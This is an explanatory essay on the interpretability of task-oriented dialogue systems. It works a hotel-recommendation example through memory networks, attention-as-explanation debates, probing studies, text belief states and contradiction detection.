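# Neuro-symbolic design and the interpretability of task-oriented dialogue systems

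## What does a task-oriented dialogue system do, and what would it mean to interpret it?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a program that helps someone complete a defined task through conversation, such as booking a hotel or finding a train. The right reply usually depends on facts that are not in the conversation, so the system fetches them from a knowledge base (KB), such as a timetable, a hotel register or the user's calendar. Early research systems handled flight reservations and bus times. In more recent systems, a large language model, which is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, can do the whole job.

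Interpreting a task-oriented dialogue system means, roughly, finding out why it gave a particular reply. This definition is rough because people want to know this for different reasons, and an explanation that suits one person can mislead another.

### One turn, from request to reply

Consider an example that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *An Interpretable Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Framework for Task-Oriented Dialogue Generation*, use to introduce NS-Dial, a system that backs its answers with chains of facts. A user asks, "Can you recommend me a hotel located in Leichhardt?" The KB holds its facts as triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Four of them matter here:

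- [Cityroom, Next_to, Palm_Lawn]
- [Palm_Lawn, Located_in, Chadstone]
- [Chadstone, Located_in, Leichhardt]
- [Gonville_Hotel, Located_in, Moorabbin]

Other triples give prices and star ratings: Cityroom is moderate with three stars, the Gonville Hotel expensive with four. The correct reply recommends Cityroom.

*End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue* (Qin, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes a conventional design in which four modules process each turn in sequence, with a KB lookup along the way. The first, natural language understanding, extracts the user's intent (find a hotel) and the slots, which are the attributes the user has given values for (area = Leichhardt). Dialogue state tracking then merges these with what the user said earlier to produce the belief state, the system's running record of the request. If the user later adds "something cheap", the tracker adds price = cheap and keeps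 the area.

The system then uses the belief state to query the KB, and the dialogue policy chooses an action based on the results. It might recommend Cityroom, ask about price if twenty hotels match, or report that no hotel matches. Finally, natural language generation puts the action into words, such as "Cityroom is a nice one there."

The lookup is the difficult step in this example. No triple links Cityroom to Leichhardt, so a plain query for hotels with Located_in = Leichhardt returns nothing, and the system, following a sensible policy, would then wrongly tell the user that there is no such hotel. Some part of the system has to join three triples to find Cityroom. Even then the result is not certain, since a hotel next to Palm Lawn could be just across the district boundary. Most people would make this inference without noticing, and it counts as correct in the dataset.

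The follow-up question about cost is much easier to answer, because it needs only one triple and a record that "it" means Cityroom. *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) names the two roles that attributes play here. An informable slot, such as the area, narrows the search, and a requestable slot, such as the price, is something the user asks about an entity.

### Separate modules or one network

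Developers call this arrangement a pipeline, and they train or write each module separately. Every handover leaves a record that a person can read. Qin and colleagues list two drawbacks: the modules cannot share what they learn, and errors propagate. Suppose the understanding module tags "Leichhardt" as the name of a hotel. The lookup then searches for a hotel called Leichhardt, the policy selects an apology, and no later module can correct the error. *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) adds the expense of having people annotate intents and dialogue states by hand for each new domain.

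End-to-end systems try to avoid both problems by training everything at once, and they come in two forms. The modular form still writes out its intermediate steps. With H for the dialogue history, B for the belief state, D for the database results, A for the chosen action and S for the reply, Qin and colleagues describe it as one model M that computes

B = M(H)

D = M(B, KB)

S = M(H, B, D, A)

with A depending on H, B and D. The full form collapses all of this into S = M(H, KB). There is no belief state and no query. The network turns the KB itself into numbers and consults it by arithmetic that is differentiable, which means that training can trace an error in the reply back through the lookup and adjust the network accordingly. An ordinary database query breaks that path.

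*Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Eric, Krishnan and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that, as it produces each word, scores every triple using its subject and relation, then adds that score to the chance of producing the triple's object. Developers can train such a model on raw conversations without labelling belief states, but they lose every step between request and reply that was expressed in words.

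### Where the symbols can sit

Neuro-symbolic systems are meant to restore some of those steps. *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (Sinha, Premsri and colleagues, 2025) defines the approach as combining neural representations and learning with symbolic representations and reasoning. Purely symbolic AI declined because engineers had to write rules for every task and the rules handled messy input poorly. Neural networks handle such input well but are hard to explain. In most of the frameworks the paper surveys, a network converts raw input into probabilities for a set of symbols, and a logical component reasons over them.

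In a dialogue system, the request, the lookup or the policy can be represented symbolically. A belief state represents the request this way, with a network converting "somewhere round Leichhardt, nothing fancy" into slots and values. NS-Dial uses symbols in the lookup, generating candidate facts such as [Cityroom, Located_in, Leichhardt] and searching for triples to support them.

STAR (Mosig, Mehri and Kober, 2020), a dataset built around flow charts, is a good example of symbols in the policy. In its chart for booking a doctor's appointment, once the system has asked for the patient's name and the doctor's name, a single arrow leads to asking for the day. A network still has to work out where the conversation is in the chart, but the chart then determines the next action.

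Where a system uses a symbol matters because the symbol makes only its own step readable. For example, a system could correctly record area = Leichhardt and still select Cityroom through a lookup that nobody can inspect.

### Datasets and scores

Research in this area relies on a few public datasets. MultiWOZ contains 10,438 written conversations between crowd workers, one playing a tourist and the other a clerk, across seven domains such as hotels and trains. The clerk's search form also served as a record of the belief state. SMD, which Eric and colleagues released with their network, has 3,031 dialogues between a driver and an in-car assistant about appointments, weather and navigation. Each dialogue has its own small KB. STAR has 5,820 dialogues covering 24 tasks, with every KB query written out.

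*Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents* (Rastogi, Zang and colleagues, 2019) presents the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset (SGD), which has over 16,000 training dialogues. SGD gives the model a schema for each service, which is a list of intents and slots described in plain English. (In STAR, "schema" means the flow chart.) The aim was to let a system handle services that were not in its training data. According to *PyTOD* (2025), 77% of the test dialogues involve such a service. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) connects this idea to the Model Context Protocol, which many current language models use to access outside tools.

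Four scores recur in the literature:

- **Joint goal accuracy** is the share of turns on which every slot of the belief state is right, so one wrong slot fails the whole turn.
- **Entity F1** runs from 0 to 100 and compares the KB entities in the system's replies with those in the human replies. It penalises both wrong entities and missing ones.
- **Success** is the share of whole dialogues in which the last entity offered in each domain fits the user's goal and the system has also supplied every detail the user had to ask for. (Inform, its usual companion, checks only the fit.)
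- **BLEU**, which comes from machine translation, measures how far the wording overlaps with a human reply.

Suppose the system answers the Leichhardt request with "Gonville Hotel is a nice one there." The reply scores zero on Entity F1, but BLEU barely changes because most of the words match the reference reply. On MultiWOZ, BLEU would not change, since researchers replace names with placeholders before computing the score.

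All of these numbers should be read with some care. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (2021) corrected labelling errors in the dataset, and every tracker tested then scored higher. SOM-DST, for example, rose from 49.5% to 64.5% joint goal accuracy in the hotel domain. In *Shades of BLEU, Flavours of Success*, Nekvinda and Dušek (2021) re-evaluated 13 systems on MultiWOZ and concluded that the published scores were not directly comparable, partly because the systems used five different placeholder styles. They also found that 174 of the 1,000 test goals occur in the training or validation data, and that a system could in theory memorise the database instead of querying it.

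Humans also score well below 100 on Entity F1. When Eric and colleagues had a second group of workers write the assistant's replies in SMD, those workers scored 60.7, presumably because two people will often mention different facts. The key-value network scored 48.0 and a hand-written, rule-based pipeline 43.8. Workers who rated replies to recorded dialogues found the pipeline's more correct than the network's (3.96 against 3.70 out of 5), though the network scored slightly higher in live conversation. The readable, rule-based pipeline trailed by much more on wording, with a BLEU of 6.6 against the network's 13.2.

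None of the four scores registers how a system got to Cityroom. A lucky guess counts the same as a three-step derivation.

### Three readers

Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people ask for interpretability when the scores used in training and testing leave out something they care about. For a dialogue system, what the scores leave out depends on who wants to interpret the system.

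The customer, who is about to spend money, wants to know whether to believe the recommendation. A short reason is enough, such as that the hotel is next to Palm Lawn, which is in Chadstone, which is in Leichhardt. The customer should also be able to correct the reason ("no, I meant the other Leichhardt").

Developers usually need an explanation after something has gone wrong. If the system wrongly recommended the Gonville Hotel, the developer needs to know whether it misread the area, failed to join the triples, or picked the wrong action. Yang and colleagues motivate NS-Dial largely by this problem, since errors are hard to trace in a network that reasons implicitly. For debugging, an inaccurate explanation is worse than none because it leads the developer to fix the wrong part.

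The auditor, perhaps a regulator or a court, cares about conduct over many conversations and about whether anyone can challenge a decision. Lipton discusses European rules that people should be able to contest algorithmic decisions, and infers that a useful explanation must rest on claims that can be proved false and offer a way to change the decision if they are. A triple such as [Chadstone, Located_in, Leichhardt] is a suitable claim because anyone can check it on a map. Auditors can also use measured performance and properties guaranteed by design, which Kim and Doshi-Velez list alongside interpretable models in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*. A guarantee that the system never books without confirmation may be more useful to an auditor than any explanation of a single reply.

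### Transparency, faithfulness and plausibility

Lipton separates two things that people call interpretability. The first, transparency, means understanding how the model works, and he applies it at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could step through the whole computation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each part has a plain meaning, like area = Leichhardt and unlike most single numbers inside a neural network. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, such as whether it provably settles on a unique solution.

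Using symbols does not guarantee all of this. A flow chart for one doctor's appointment is easy to simulate, but Lipton points out that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these three levels and calls interpretability ill-defined, so Lipton's advice to state which sense one means still applies.

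The alternative to transparency is explanation after the fact, which Lipton calls post-hoc. A second network might take the finished reply as input and generate the explanation "I chose Cityroom because it is in Leichhardt." If that network was trained to imitate human explanations, it will produce good imitations regardless of how the first network produced the reply.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, provide terms for this gap. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning that produced the output. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would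 make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show how the system computed its answer. Such a system might serve a customer well, but its explanations would not help a developer understand how it works.

Two of their conclusions apply to neuro-symbolic design. First, the statement that a model is "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it, so a printed chain of triples needs the same scrutiny as any other explanation. Second, faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so it should be judged by whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

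Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot settle that question, because their answers measure plausibility. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which builds on Jacovi and Goldberg, requires a check that could prove the explanation wrong, and looks for one in how the model behaves under intervention. Intervening on a dialogue system means changing an intermediate representation by hand and seeing whether the output changes to match.

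In the Leichhardt example, a developer could change area = Leichhardt to area = Moorabbin in the belief state and let the system continue. The reply should then recommend the Gonville Hotel. In a strict pipeline it must, provided the later modules work, because they receive only the edited belief state. In a modular end-to-end system, the reply also depends on the dialogue history H, where the user still asks for Leichhardt, so the network may still recommend Cityroom. The developer can measure how far the belief state determines the reply by repeating the edit over many dialogues and calculating the share of replies that match the edited state.

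## What does a system hide when its reasoning is implicit?

A full end-to-end system has no belief state for a developer to edit, and its first readable output is the reply. Yang and colleagues call this implicit reasoning. Two systems from 2018 and 2019 are small enough to work through by hand.

### From the question to "Cityroom"

*Mem2Seq* (Madotto, Wu and Fung, 2018) describes a system that keeps the conversation and the KB in a single memory. Each KB triple has its own position in the memory, and so does each word of the conversation, which is tagged with its speaker and turn. A table learned in training converts every word into a vector, or list of numbers. The vector for a triple is the sum of the vectors for its subject, relation and object.

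Mem2Seq can copy only the object of a triple into its reply. For the Leichhardt request, it therefore can't copy the hotel's name from [Cityroom, Next_to, Palm_Lawn], where Cityroom is the subject. A developer would also have to store the reversed triple, [Palm_Lawn, Next_to, Cityroom].

Another vector, the query q, represents what the system needs at that moment. For each memory position i, the system multiplies q by the position's vector cᵢ, number by number, and adds up the products. This gives a score, which is high when the two vectors are similar. It then converts the scores into attention weights, which sum to one:

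pᵢ = exp(q · cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · cⱼ)

Next, it uses the weights to average the memory into one vector and adds the result to the query:

new q = q + Σᵢ pᵢ c′ᵢ

Here c′ᵢ is the vector for the same position in the next pass, since each pass has its own table of word vectors. The system repeats this for a fixed number of passes, which the paper calls hops. Ideally, the passes would go from Leichhardt to Chadstone, then to Palm Lawn, then to Cityroom.

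The table below works through two passes over three facts, with invented vectors of two numbers each and a starting query of (2, 0).

| Fact | Vector, pass 1 | Score | Weight | Vector, pass 2 | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Chadstone, Located_in, Leichhardt] | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 2) | 2.35 | 0.22 |
| [Palm_Lawn, Next_to, Cityroom] | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | 3.51 | 0.71 |
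| [Moorabbin, Contains, Gonville_Hotel] | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.24 | (1, −1) | 1.16 | 0.07 |

After the first pass, the weighted average is (0.33, 1.18), so the query becomes (2.33, 1.18). In the last pass the weights act as a pointer, and the system copies the object with the highest weight, Cityroom.

Mem2Seq repeats these passes for every word of the reply, with a new query each time. For words like "is a nice one there", the pointer selects a special empty position, and the system then chooses the word from its ordinary vocabulary.

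In training, if a word in the human reply also occurs in memory, the target is the last memory position that holds it. This specifies only where the final pass should end up, so the earlier passes can do whatever helps reach that position.

More passes do not reliably mean more reasoning. In bAbI dialog, a set of simulated restaurant bookings, one task is to recommend restaurants in order of rating. Going from one pass to three on that task raised the share of correct replies from 87.0% to 94.5%. On the in-car dialogues of SMD, Entity F1 rose from 32.4 with one pass to 33.4 with three, then fell to 23.6 with six.

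Wu, Socher and Xiong (2019), in *Global-to-local Memory Pointer Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (GLMP), added two stages to this design. The system first multiplies the vector at each memory position by a value it assigns between 0 and 1, to reduce the influence of material the reply is unlikely to need. It then writes a sketch of the reply with a tag in place of the entity, such as "@poi is a nice one there", where "poi" means point of interest, and a second pointer replaces the tag with an entity. GLMP reached an Entity F1 of 59.97 on SMD.

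GLMP gives a developer more to inspect. The sketch shows that the system is recommending something, and the filter values look like a list of the facts it treated as relevant, but a fact's training target is 1 only if its object appears in the human reply, and 0 otherwise. When the reply is "Cityroom is a nice one there", [Palm_Lawn, Located_in, Chadstone] and [Chadstone, Located_in, Leichhardt] both get a target of 0, so training pushes their filter values down even though these facts justify the answer.

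### What the numbers leave out

A developer can print every number in these systems, so nothing is secret in that sense. The trouble is that the numbers do not directly answer the questions that people have about a reply:

- Which facts decided the answer?
- Which other hotels did the system reject, and on what grounds?
- Did it look the hotel up, or remember it from training?
- Did anything the user said earlier make a difference?

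The final weights for the facts in the table don't show how much each fact affected the result. The Gonville Hotel fact has a final weight of only 0.07, but deleting it and redoing the arithmetic lowers Cityroom's weight from 0.71 to 0.56, because the Gonville fact helped shape the query in the first pass. Deleting the Chadstone fact makes the system recommend the Gonville Hotel. Anyone can check this example on paper because it has only three facts and two passes. Doing the same for the SMD dialogues would be much harder, since they average 66 knowledge-base facts each and the real vectors have up to 512 numbers.

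Implicit reasoning leaves no record of why the system rejected an option. If it rejected the Gonville Hotel with a weight of 0.07, that number wouldn't show whether the cause was the hotel's district, its price or an accident of training.

Copying a hotel's name also doesn't show that the system looked the hotel up. Training adjusts every word's vector, including the one for "Cityroom". If Cityroom was often the right answer in the training dialogues, its vector may score well against almost any query about hotels. The pointer would then copy the name from the KB for reasons that have little to do with the hotel's details there.

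### Do earlier turns count?

One way to find out what information a system uses is to damage the conversation and see whether the output gets worse. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained three kinds of network on intact conversations, then altered the test conversations in ten ways. They measured perplexity, which is 1 if a model predicts the human reply perfectly and rises as its predictions get worse. They assumed that a model makes little use of information if destroying it barely raises perplexity.

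The table shows results on the full bAbI restaurant task. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes words one after another, while the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, processes them all together.

| Change to the conversation | LSTM with attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None (perplexity) | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Turns shuffled | +41.21 | +0.38 |
| Turns reversed | +34.32 | +0.62 |
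| Words shuffled within each turn | +0.25 | 0.00 |
| Only the last turn kept | +9.14 | +4.06 |

The two networks score almost the same on intact conversations, so the usual test score doesn't show how differently they use the history. The transformer, a tiny model with two layers, needed the earlier turns but made little use of their order and no use of word order within a turn.

An increase of 0.38 on a base of 1.07 is about a third, which is not negligible. The LSTM's huge increases may be partly due to input unlike anything in its training, rather than to skilful use of the order.

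A model may also ignore history because the task rarely requires it. *Investigating Effect of Dialogue History in Multilingual Task Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) reports that a model given one turn of history produced exactly the right output 78.6% of the time, against 84.5% with four turns. Most examples did not need even two turns. On the few that referred further back, the one-turn model was right on 40.7% and a three-turn model on 83.0%. Averages like Sankar's can hide these cases, which are the ones where a user would notice the failure.

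These networks are now obsolete, but the question applies equally to language models that write a database query straight from the conversation. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) tested eight such models, ranging from about 7 to 70 billion parameters, on MultiWOZ and SGD. Blocking a model's access to the words in which the user had stated a value reduced the share of correct values from between 47% and 61% to between 20% and 24%. Blocking an equally long stretch elsewhere changed the share by less than one percentage point, so these models clearly use earlier turns.

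Turns that the user has taken back also affect the model's preference. Suppose the user asks for Leichhardt and later says, "Actually, make it Moorabbin." Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of dialogues in which the same early value still applied in one dialogue and had been replaced in the other, and then hid the early mention. This shifted the model's preference away from that value by an average of 14.66 units of log-probability when the value still applied and 6.31 when it had been replaced. Even the smaller shift changes the odds by a factor of about 550.

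The old mention's influence also lasted. In a separate test on real changes of mind in SGD, four of the eight models depended more on the old mention than on the new one by four turns after the change. Hiding the outdated mention fixed some of the real errors in which models searched for an outdated value: 17 of 28 in one model and 47 of 121 in another. This works only as a diagnosis, because the researchers had to know in advance which mention was outdated.

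A system's own earlier replies can matter too. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) introduces Turn Surgery, a test that changes one of the assistant's replies at a time and replays the user's recorded messages to identify the influential ones. This is much closer to what a developer needs than shuffling a whole conversation, because it tests individual turns.

### Reading the hidden states

Researchers can also look for the missing belief state inside the network by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts something like the user's intent from the network's hidden activations. They keep the network fixed while they train the probe. If the probe succeeds, the information must already be in the activations.

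Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, probed chit-chat models on eight tasks, including identifying intents from SGD. The probe identified 47.2% of the intents from the final encoder states of a small transformer, which are all that its decoder receives, and 70.9% from a plain average of the same model's word vectors. The encoder's processing had made the intent harder to recover. Training on conversations with shuffled turns changed the average probe score by at most two points, which fits Sankar's findings.

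This is limited evidence about booking systems, since a chit-chat model has little reason to keep track of intents. Wu and Xiong (2020) provided more direct evidence in *Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models*, where they probed 12 pre-trained language models on task-oriented data. Most scored above 75 out of 100 on identifying what a system's turn was doing, such as recommending or asking, but below 30 on identifying which slots it involved. Models that had seen dialogue in pre-training generally did better.

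Six years later, the slots are much easier to read. Dokme and Heck's probes, applied just before the model writes its query, could identify the active slots with an F1 of 75 to 81 out of 100, but they recovered the exact value only 18% to 31% of the time. The probes recovered the value at least 96% of the time from the place where the user had said it.

A developer could therefore tell from the probes that the user has specified an area, but usually not which one. The models do not seem to gather the request into one up-to-date record before acting. The value often becomes readable only once the slot's name is in place. When the researchers supplied the name, the probes recovered the value 62% to 94% of the time.

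A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Saleh and colleagues warned that a network might encode something well and then fail to use it in its reply, and Dokme and Heck later found cases of this. One 7-billion-parameter model left 687 of the users' constraints out of its queries. In 197 of these cases, the probe showed the slot as active and the model did not prefer a wrong value for it, so a developer who relied on the probe alone would have missed the omission.

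Probes can still be useful. Dokme and Heck built a controller that uses the slot probe to add or remove constraints, taking the values from the user's words. Across five models, the controller raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8% to 62.1% and task success from 27.2% to 37.1%.

### Can attention weights serve as the explanation?

Attention weights require no extra computation and look like an explanation of a model's output. Madotto and colleagues published a heat map of Mem2Seq's attention weights, with dark squares over the facts the model copied. In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether such maps explain anything. They studied small text classifiers rather than dialogue systems, but the mechanism was similar. An LSTM produces a vector for each word, the classifier averages these vectors using attention weights, and a final layer makes the prediction.

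Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of which words matter. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each word. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), the average was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Both figures were around 0.65 in a simpler network that did not mix information between words before applying attention. This suggests that the mixing causes much of the disagreement. The LSTM's vector for "waste" already carries information about the surrounding words when it gets its weight.

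They also reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. For each text, they searched for the most different set of weights that moved the output by no more than 0.01, and they often found a very different one. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", with the same prediction. Exceptions included hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words seem to have determined the prediction and moving the weights away from them changed it.

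Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this test gave the search for alternative weights too much freedom. Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a real network computes them with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Nobody had shown that a trained network would produce the alternative weights. They also argued that attention offers one explanation, not necessarily the only one.

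They proposed four tests of their own:

- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On the two news datasets this hardly hurt (96.4 to 96.0 on one of them), so those datasets could not tell us much about attention. On diabetes, the score fell from 77.5 to 70.6.
- They retrained the same network from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. For sentiment in short sentences they were quite stable, but for patients without diabetes they already varied a lot.
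- They gave the learned weights to a simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. On diabetes, this network scored 75.3 with the learned weights, 69.9 when it learned its own and 40.4 with equal weights.
- They trained whole networks to make the same predictions with different weights. This was possible, but the weights differed less than the ones Jain and Wallace had found, and they usually worked badly in the simpler network (50.3 on diabetes).

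The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights contain information about which words matter for a task. But a word can be useful to a second network even if the first network didn't rely on it in a particular case, and developers have to debug particular cases. I think Jain and Wallace's warning still applies to debugging: a heat map alone cannot establish that "waste" was responsible.

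Mem2Seq uses attention in two ways. In the last pass, the weights are the pointer, so moving the highest weight from Cityroom to the Gonville Hotel makes the system copy "Gonville Hotel". The heat map for this pass therefore shows faithfully where the word came from. In the earlier passes, the weights only feed an average, as they do in the classifiers, and different weights might well lead to the same hotel. These earlier passes would also have to connect Leichhardt to Palm Lawn. The heat map is therefore less trustworthy as an account of the system's reasoning than of its copying, which was already fairly obvious.

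Later work mostly moved away from raw attention weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions the use of attention to get faithful importance scores when other methods, such as gradients, are designed to produce them. It is also unclear whether attention maps help users. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where the weights agree well with measured importance, and still concluded from human studies that the maps were unsuitable for building trust and reliance.

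Large language models have many sets of attention weights, called heads. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) note that averaging these weights is an unreliable way to tell which parts of the input influenced an output. Their method, AT2, deletes parts of the input, observes the effect on the output, and learns from this how much each head's weights should count. It then performs about as well as methods that need many deletions for every answer, with much less computation. So attention can be good evidence about what influenced an output, but only after someone has calibrated it against interventions.

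### Looked up or remembered?

Even deletion can miss a fact that the model uses. Suppose a language model learned in training that Chadstone is in Leichhardt. If we delete that fact from the KB, the model may still recommend Cityroom, and the fact will then get a score near zero, just as an irrelevant fact would.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested whether attribution methods, which score how much each passage contributed to a model's answer, can be adapted to distinguish passages the model already knows from new ones. They trained three open language models on one collection of cybersecurity texts and withheld another. They then gave the models 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with three passages from either collection, and used four adapted methods to label the passages as known or new. The best method was right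 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The training also changed which passages the methods ranked highest, although the questions and passages stayed the same, so the scores partly reflect what the model already knew. The study used exam-style questions and a short extra round of training, so the figures may not carry over exactly to booking systems or to facts from a model's original training. But any method that works by removing text has the same basic problem, because removing a fact from the input does not remove it from the model.

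A more direct check for a dialogue system is to use names that the model cannot have seen. Madotto and colleagues ran a version of this check on bAbI. With familiar restaurants and other values, Mem2Seq got 97.9% of replies right and completed 69.6% of dialogues without a mistake. With values that never occurred in training, those figures fell to 84.5% and 2.3%. The second drop is much steeper because errors add up over a long conversation. But new names would not have affected the accuracy of a system that simply read its answers out of the KB.

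## Does writing down the user's request make the system readable?

If language models keep no single up-to-date record of a user's request, as Dokme and Heck's probes suggest, a natural response is to train the system to write one down. Researchers have tried belief states written as text, codes that the network learns, and small programs. A developer can read all of these with some effort, but they differ in how much of the reply they determine.

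### A belief state written as text

Many earlier belief trackers had a separate classifier for each slot, which chose from a fixed list of values. Lei, Jin and colleagues (2018), in *Sequicity*, replaced the classifiers with a short piece of text that the network writes itself. At turn t, the network reads the previous belief state B(t−1), the previous reply R(t−1) and the user's new message U(t). It then works in two stages:

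B(t) = seq2seq(B(t−1), R(t−1), U(t))

R(t) = seq2seq(B(t−1), R(t−1), U(t) | B(t), k(t))

Here "seq2seq" is a network that turns one sequence of words into another. Between the two stages, the system uses B(t) to search the knowledge base. The network then receives a signal, k(t), that indicates only whether the search found no match, one match or several.

Suppose a user asks for Italian food and then adds, "I want cheap ones." The belief state grows from "Italian" to "Italian ; cheap". If the user then asks for the address and phone number, those two slot names go into a second field for requested details. The first field holds only values, which become ambiguous once a system covers several domains. For example, "centre" could apply to a hotel or a restaurant. Zhang, Ou and Yu therefore added the domain and slot names in *Task-Oriented Dialog Systems that Consider Multiple Appropriate Responses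 under the Same Context* (2019).

Sequicity does not process older turns again, which makes debugging easier. Suppose the user first asks for Leichhardt and then switches to Moorabbin. From the next turn on, Leichhardt can influence the system only if it is still in the belief state or the last reply, both of which a developer can see. To help with such changes, Lei and colleagues use a small script that detects two values for the same slot and keeps the newer one, but it works only for values in a predefined table.

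Their experiments show how much the search depends on this text. On the in-car dialogues of SMD, the system produced the right search constraints in 84.5% of dialogues. Without the belief state, the figure was 62.8%, although that version also had to read the whole conversation, which may have made its task harder. Removing k(t) instead left the figure at 84.5%, as it should, because the search comes first. But the replies got worse at supplying the details that users had requested, with the score falling from 0.811 to 0.759.

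The reply is harder to account for. In the second stage, Sequicity can attend to and copy words from only the belief state, but it starts from the first stage's final hidden vector, which can carry anything from the user's message.

SimpleTOD drops even this restriction. In *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Hosseini-Asl, McCann and colleagues (2020) trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 to write the belief state, action and reply as one continuous text. The table shows what their strongest model wrote after a user asked for a train to Ely on Sunday, with the notation slightly tidied.

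| Part of the sequence | What the model wrote | After filling the placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Belief state | train day sunday, train destination ely | |
| Database result | (this version leaves it out) | |
| Action | train: inform choice, day, leave, depart, dest, arrive, id; offer booking | |
| Reply, first sentence | there are [count] trains leaving [place] on [day] | There are 10 trains leaving Cambridge on Sunday |
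| Reply, second sentence | [id] leaves [place] at [time] and arrives in [place] at [time] | TR3177 leaves Cambridge at 9:50 and arrives in Ely at 10:07 |
| Reply, last sentence | would you like to book a ticket? | (no change) |

The belief state is correct and explains why the trains go to Ely on Sunday, but not why the system offered a particular train. The human clerk in the original dialogue had the same information and instead asked what time the user wanted to arrive. The action line records the offer but gives no reason for it. Cambridge, which the user had not mentioned, presumably came from the matching database rows when a separate step filled in the placeholders.

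SimpleTOD can draw on both the entire conversation and its own belief state when it generates a reply, and the text doesn't show which it relied on. One result hints that the belief state matters less than its position in the sequence suggests. Going from six layers to twelve raised joint goal accuracy from 54.5% to 55.8%, but Success fell from 70.5% to 61.7%. If the replies depended mainly on the belief state, slightly better belief states should not have come with much worse task completion. This is weak evidence because it compares two models on one dataset.

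The highest-scoring version also writes replies such as "there are [count] trains" without receiving any information about whether the search found trains. On MultiWOZ 2.1, the combined score (BLEU plus the average of Inform and Success) was 92.98 without the database result and 90.24 when the model was given the number of matches. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues attribute the difference partly to names that differ between the dataset's belief states and its database.

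### Can the reply contradict the record?

A belief state determines the database query, but the network still chooses the words of the reply. Even if the belief state holds area = Leichhardt and the search returns Cityroom, the reply could recommend the Gonville Hotel. Sequicity's worked example has a mild mismatch, with a belief state of "Italian ; cheap" and a reply that offers a cheap restaurant serving "western food". Italian food is western, but a user might wonder whether the system had understood the request.

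Qin, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD*, tested how well software can detect contradictions in replies. They took dialogues from SMD and altered many of the final replies. A script swapped entities so that the reply contradicted the KB, and annotators rewrote replies to contradict either the user's latest message or the earlier conversation. In one example, the user wants a route to Valero, a gas station, that avoids heavy traffic. The altered reply contradicts the user's message, the earlier conversation and the KB by giving a route to Willows Market and mentioning heavy traffic on the way, although the KB lists no traffic there.

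The best detector was BART, a pre-trained language model. The first three rows of the table give F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the detector had to identify | BART | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of the latest message | 0.744 | 0.962 |
| Contradiction of the earlier conversation | 0.510 | 0.805 |
| Contradiction of the KB | 0.761 | 0.920 |
| All three judgements right | 51.3% | 93.2% |

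The researchers inserted contradictions into about 65% of the replies in the dataset, so that figure doesn't measure how often real systems contradict themselves. They also applied the detector to the output of four end-to-end systems, including Mem2Seq and GLMP, and its scores correlated at 0.9 with human judgements. With only four systems, the correlation could be due to chance. A detector that gets half of its cases wrong might still rank systems sensibly, but a developer could not rely on it to judge a single reply.

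Some of BART's mistakes suggest a use for belief states. In one dialogue the user asks, "can i have the address", and BART misses the contradiction because it doesn't work out which restaurant the user means. A good belief state would already contain the restaurant's name, so checking for the contradiction would only require comparing two names.

*Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) treats each slot value or count in a dialogue as a variable and uses a constraint solver to test whether the values are consistent with each other and with the knowledge base (KB). For example, if a reply mentions three Spanish restaurants, the KB must contain three. On 108 dialogues, half of them deliberately corrupted, the solver classified 91.6% correctly when it worked from MultiWOZ's human annotations. When GPT-4o extracted the variables, the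 figure fell to 75.9%, mainly because of extraction errors, so the check depends on an accurate record of the dialogue.

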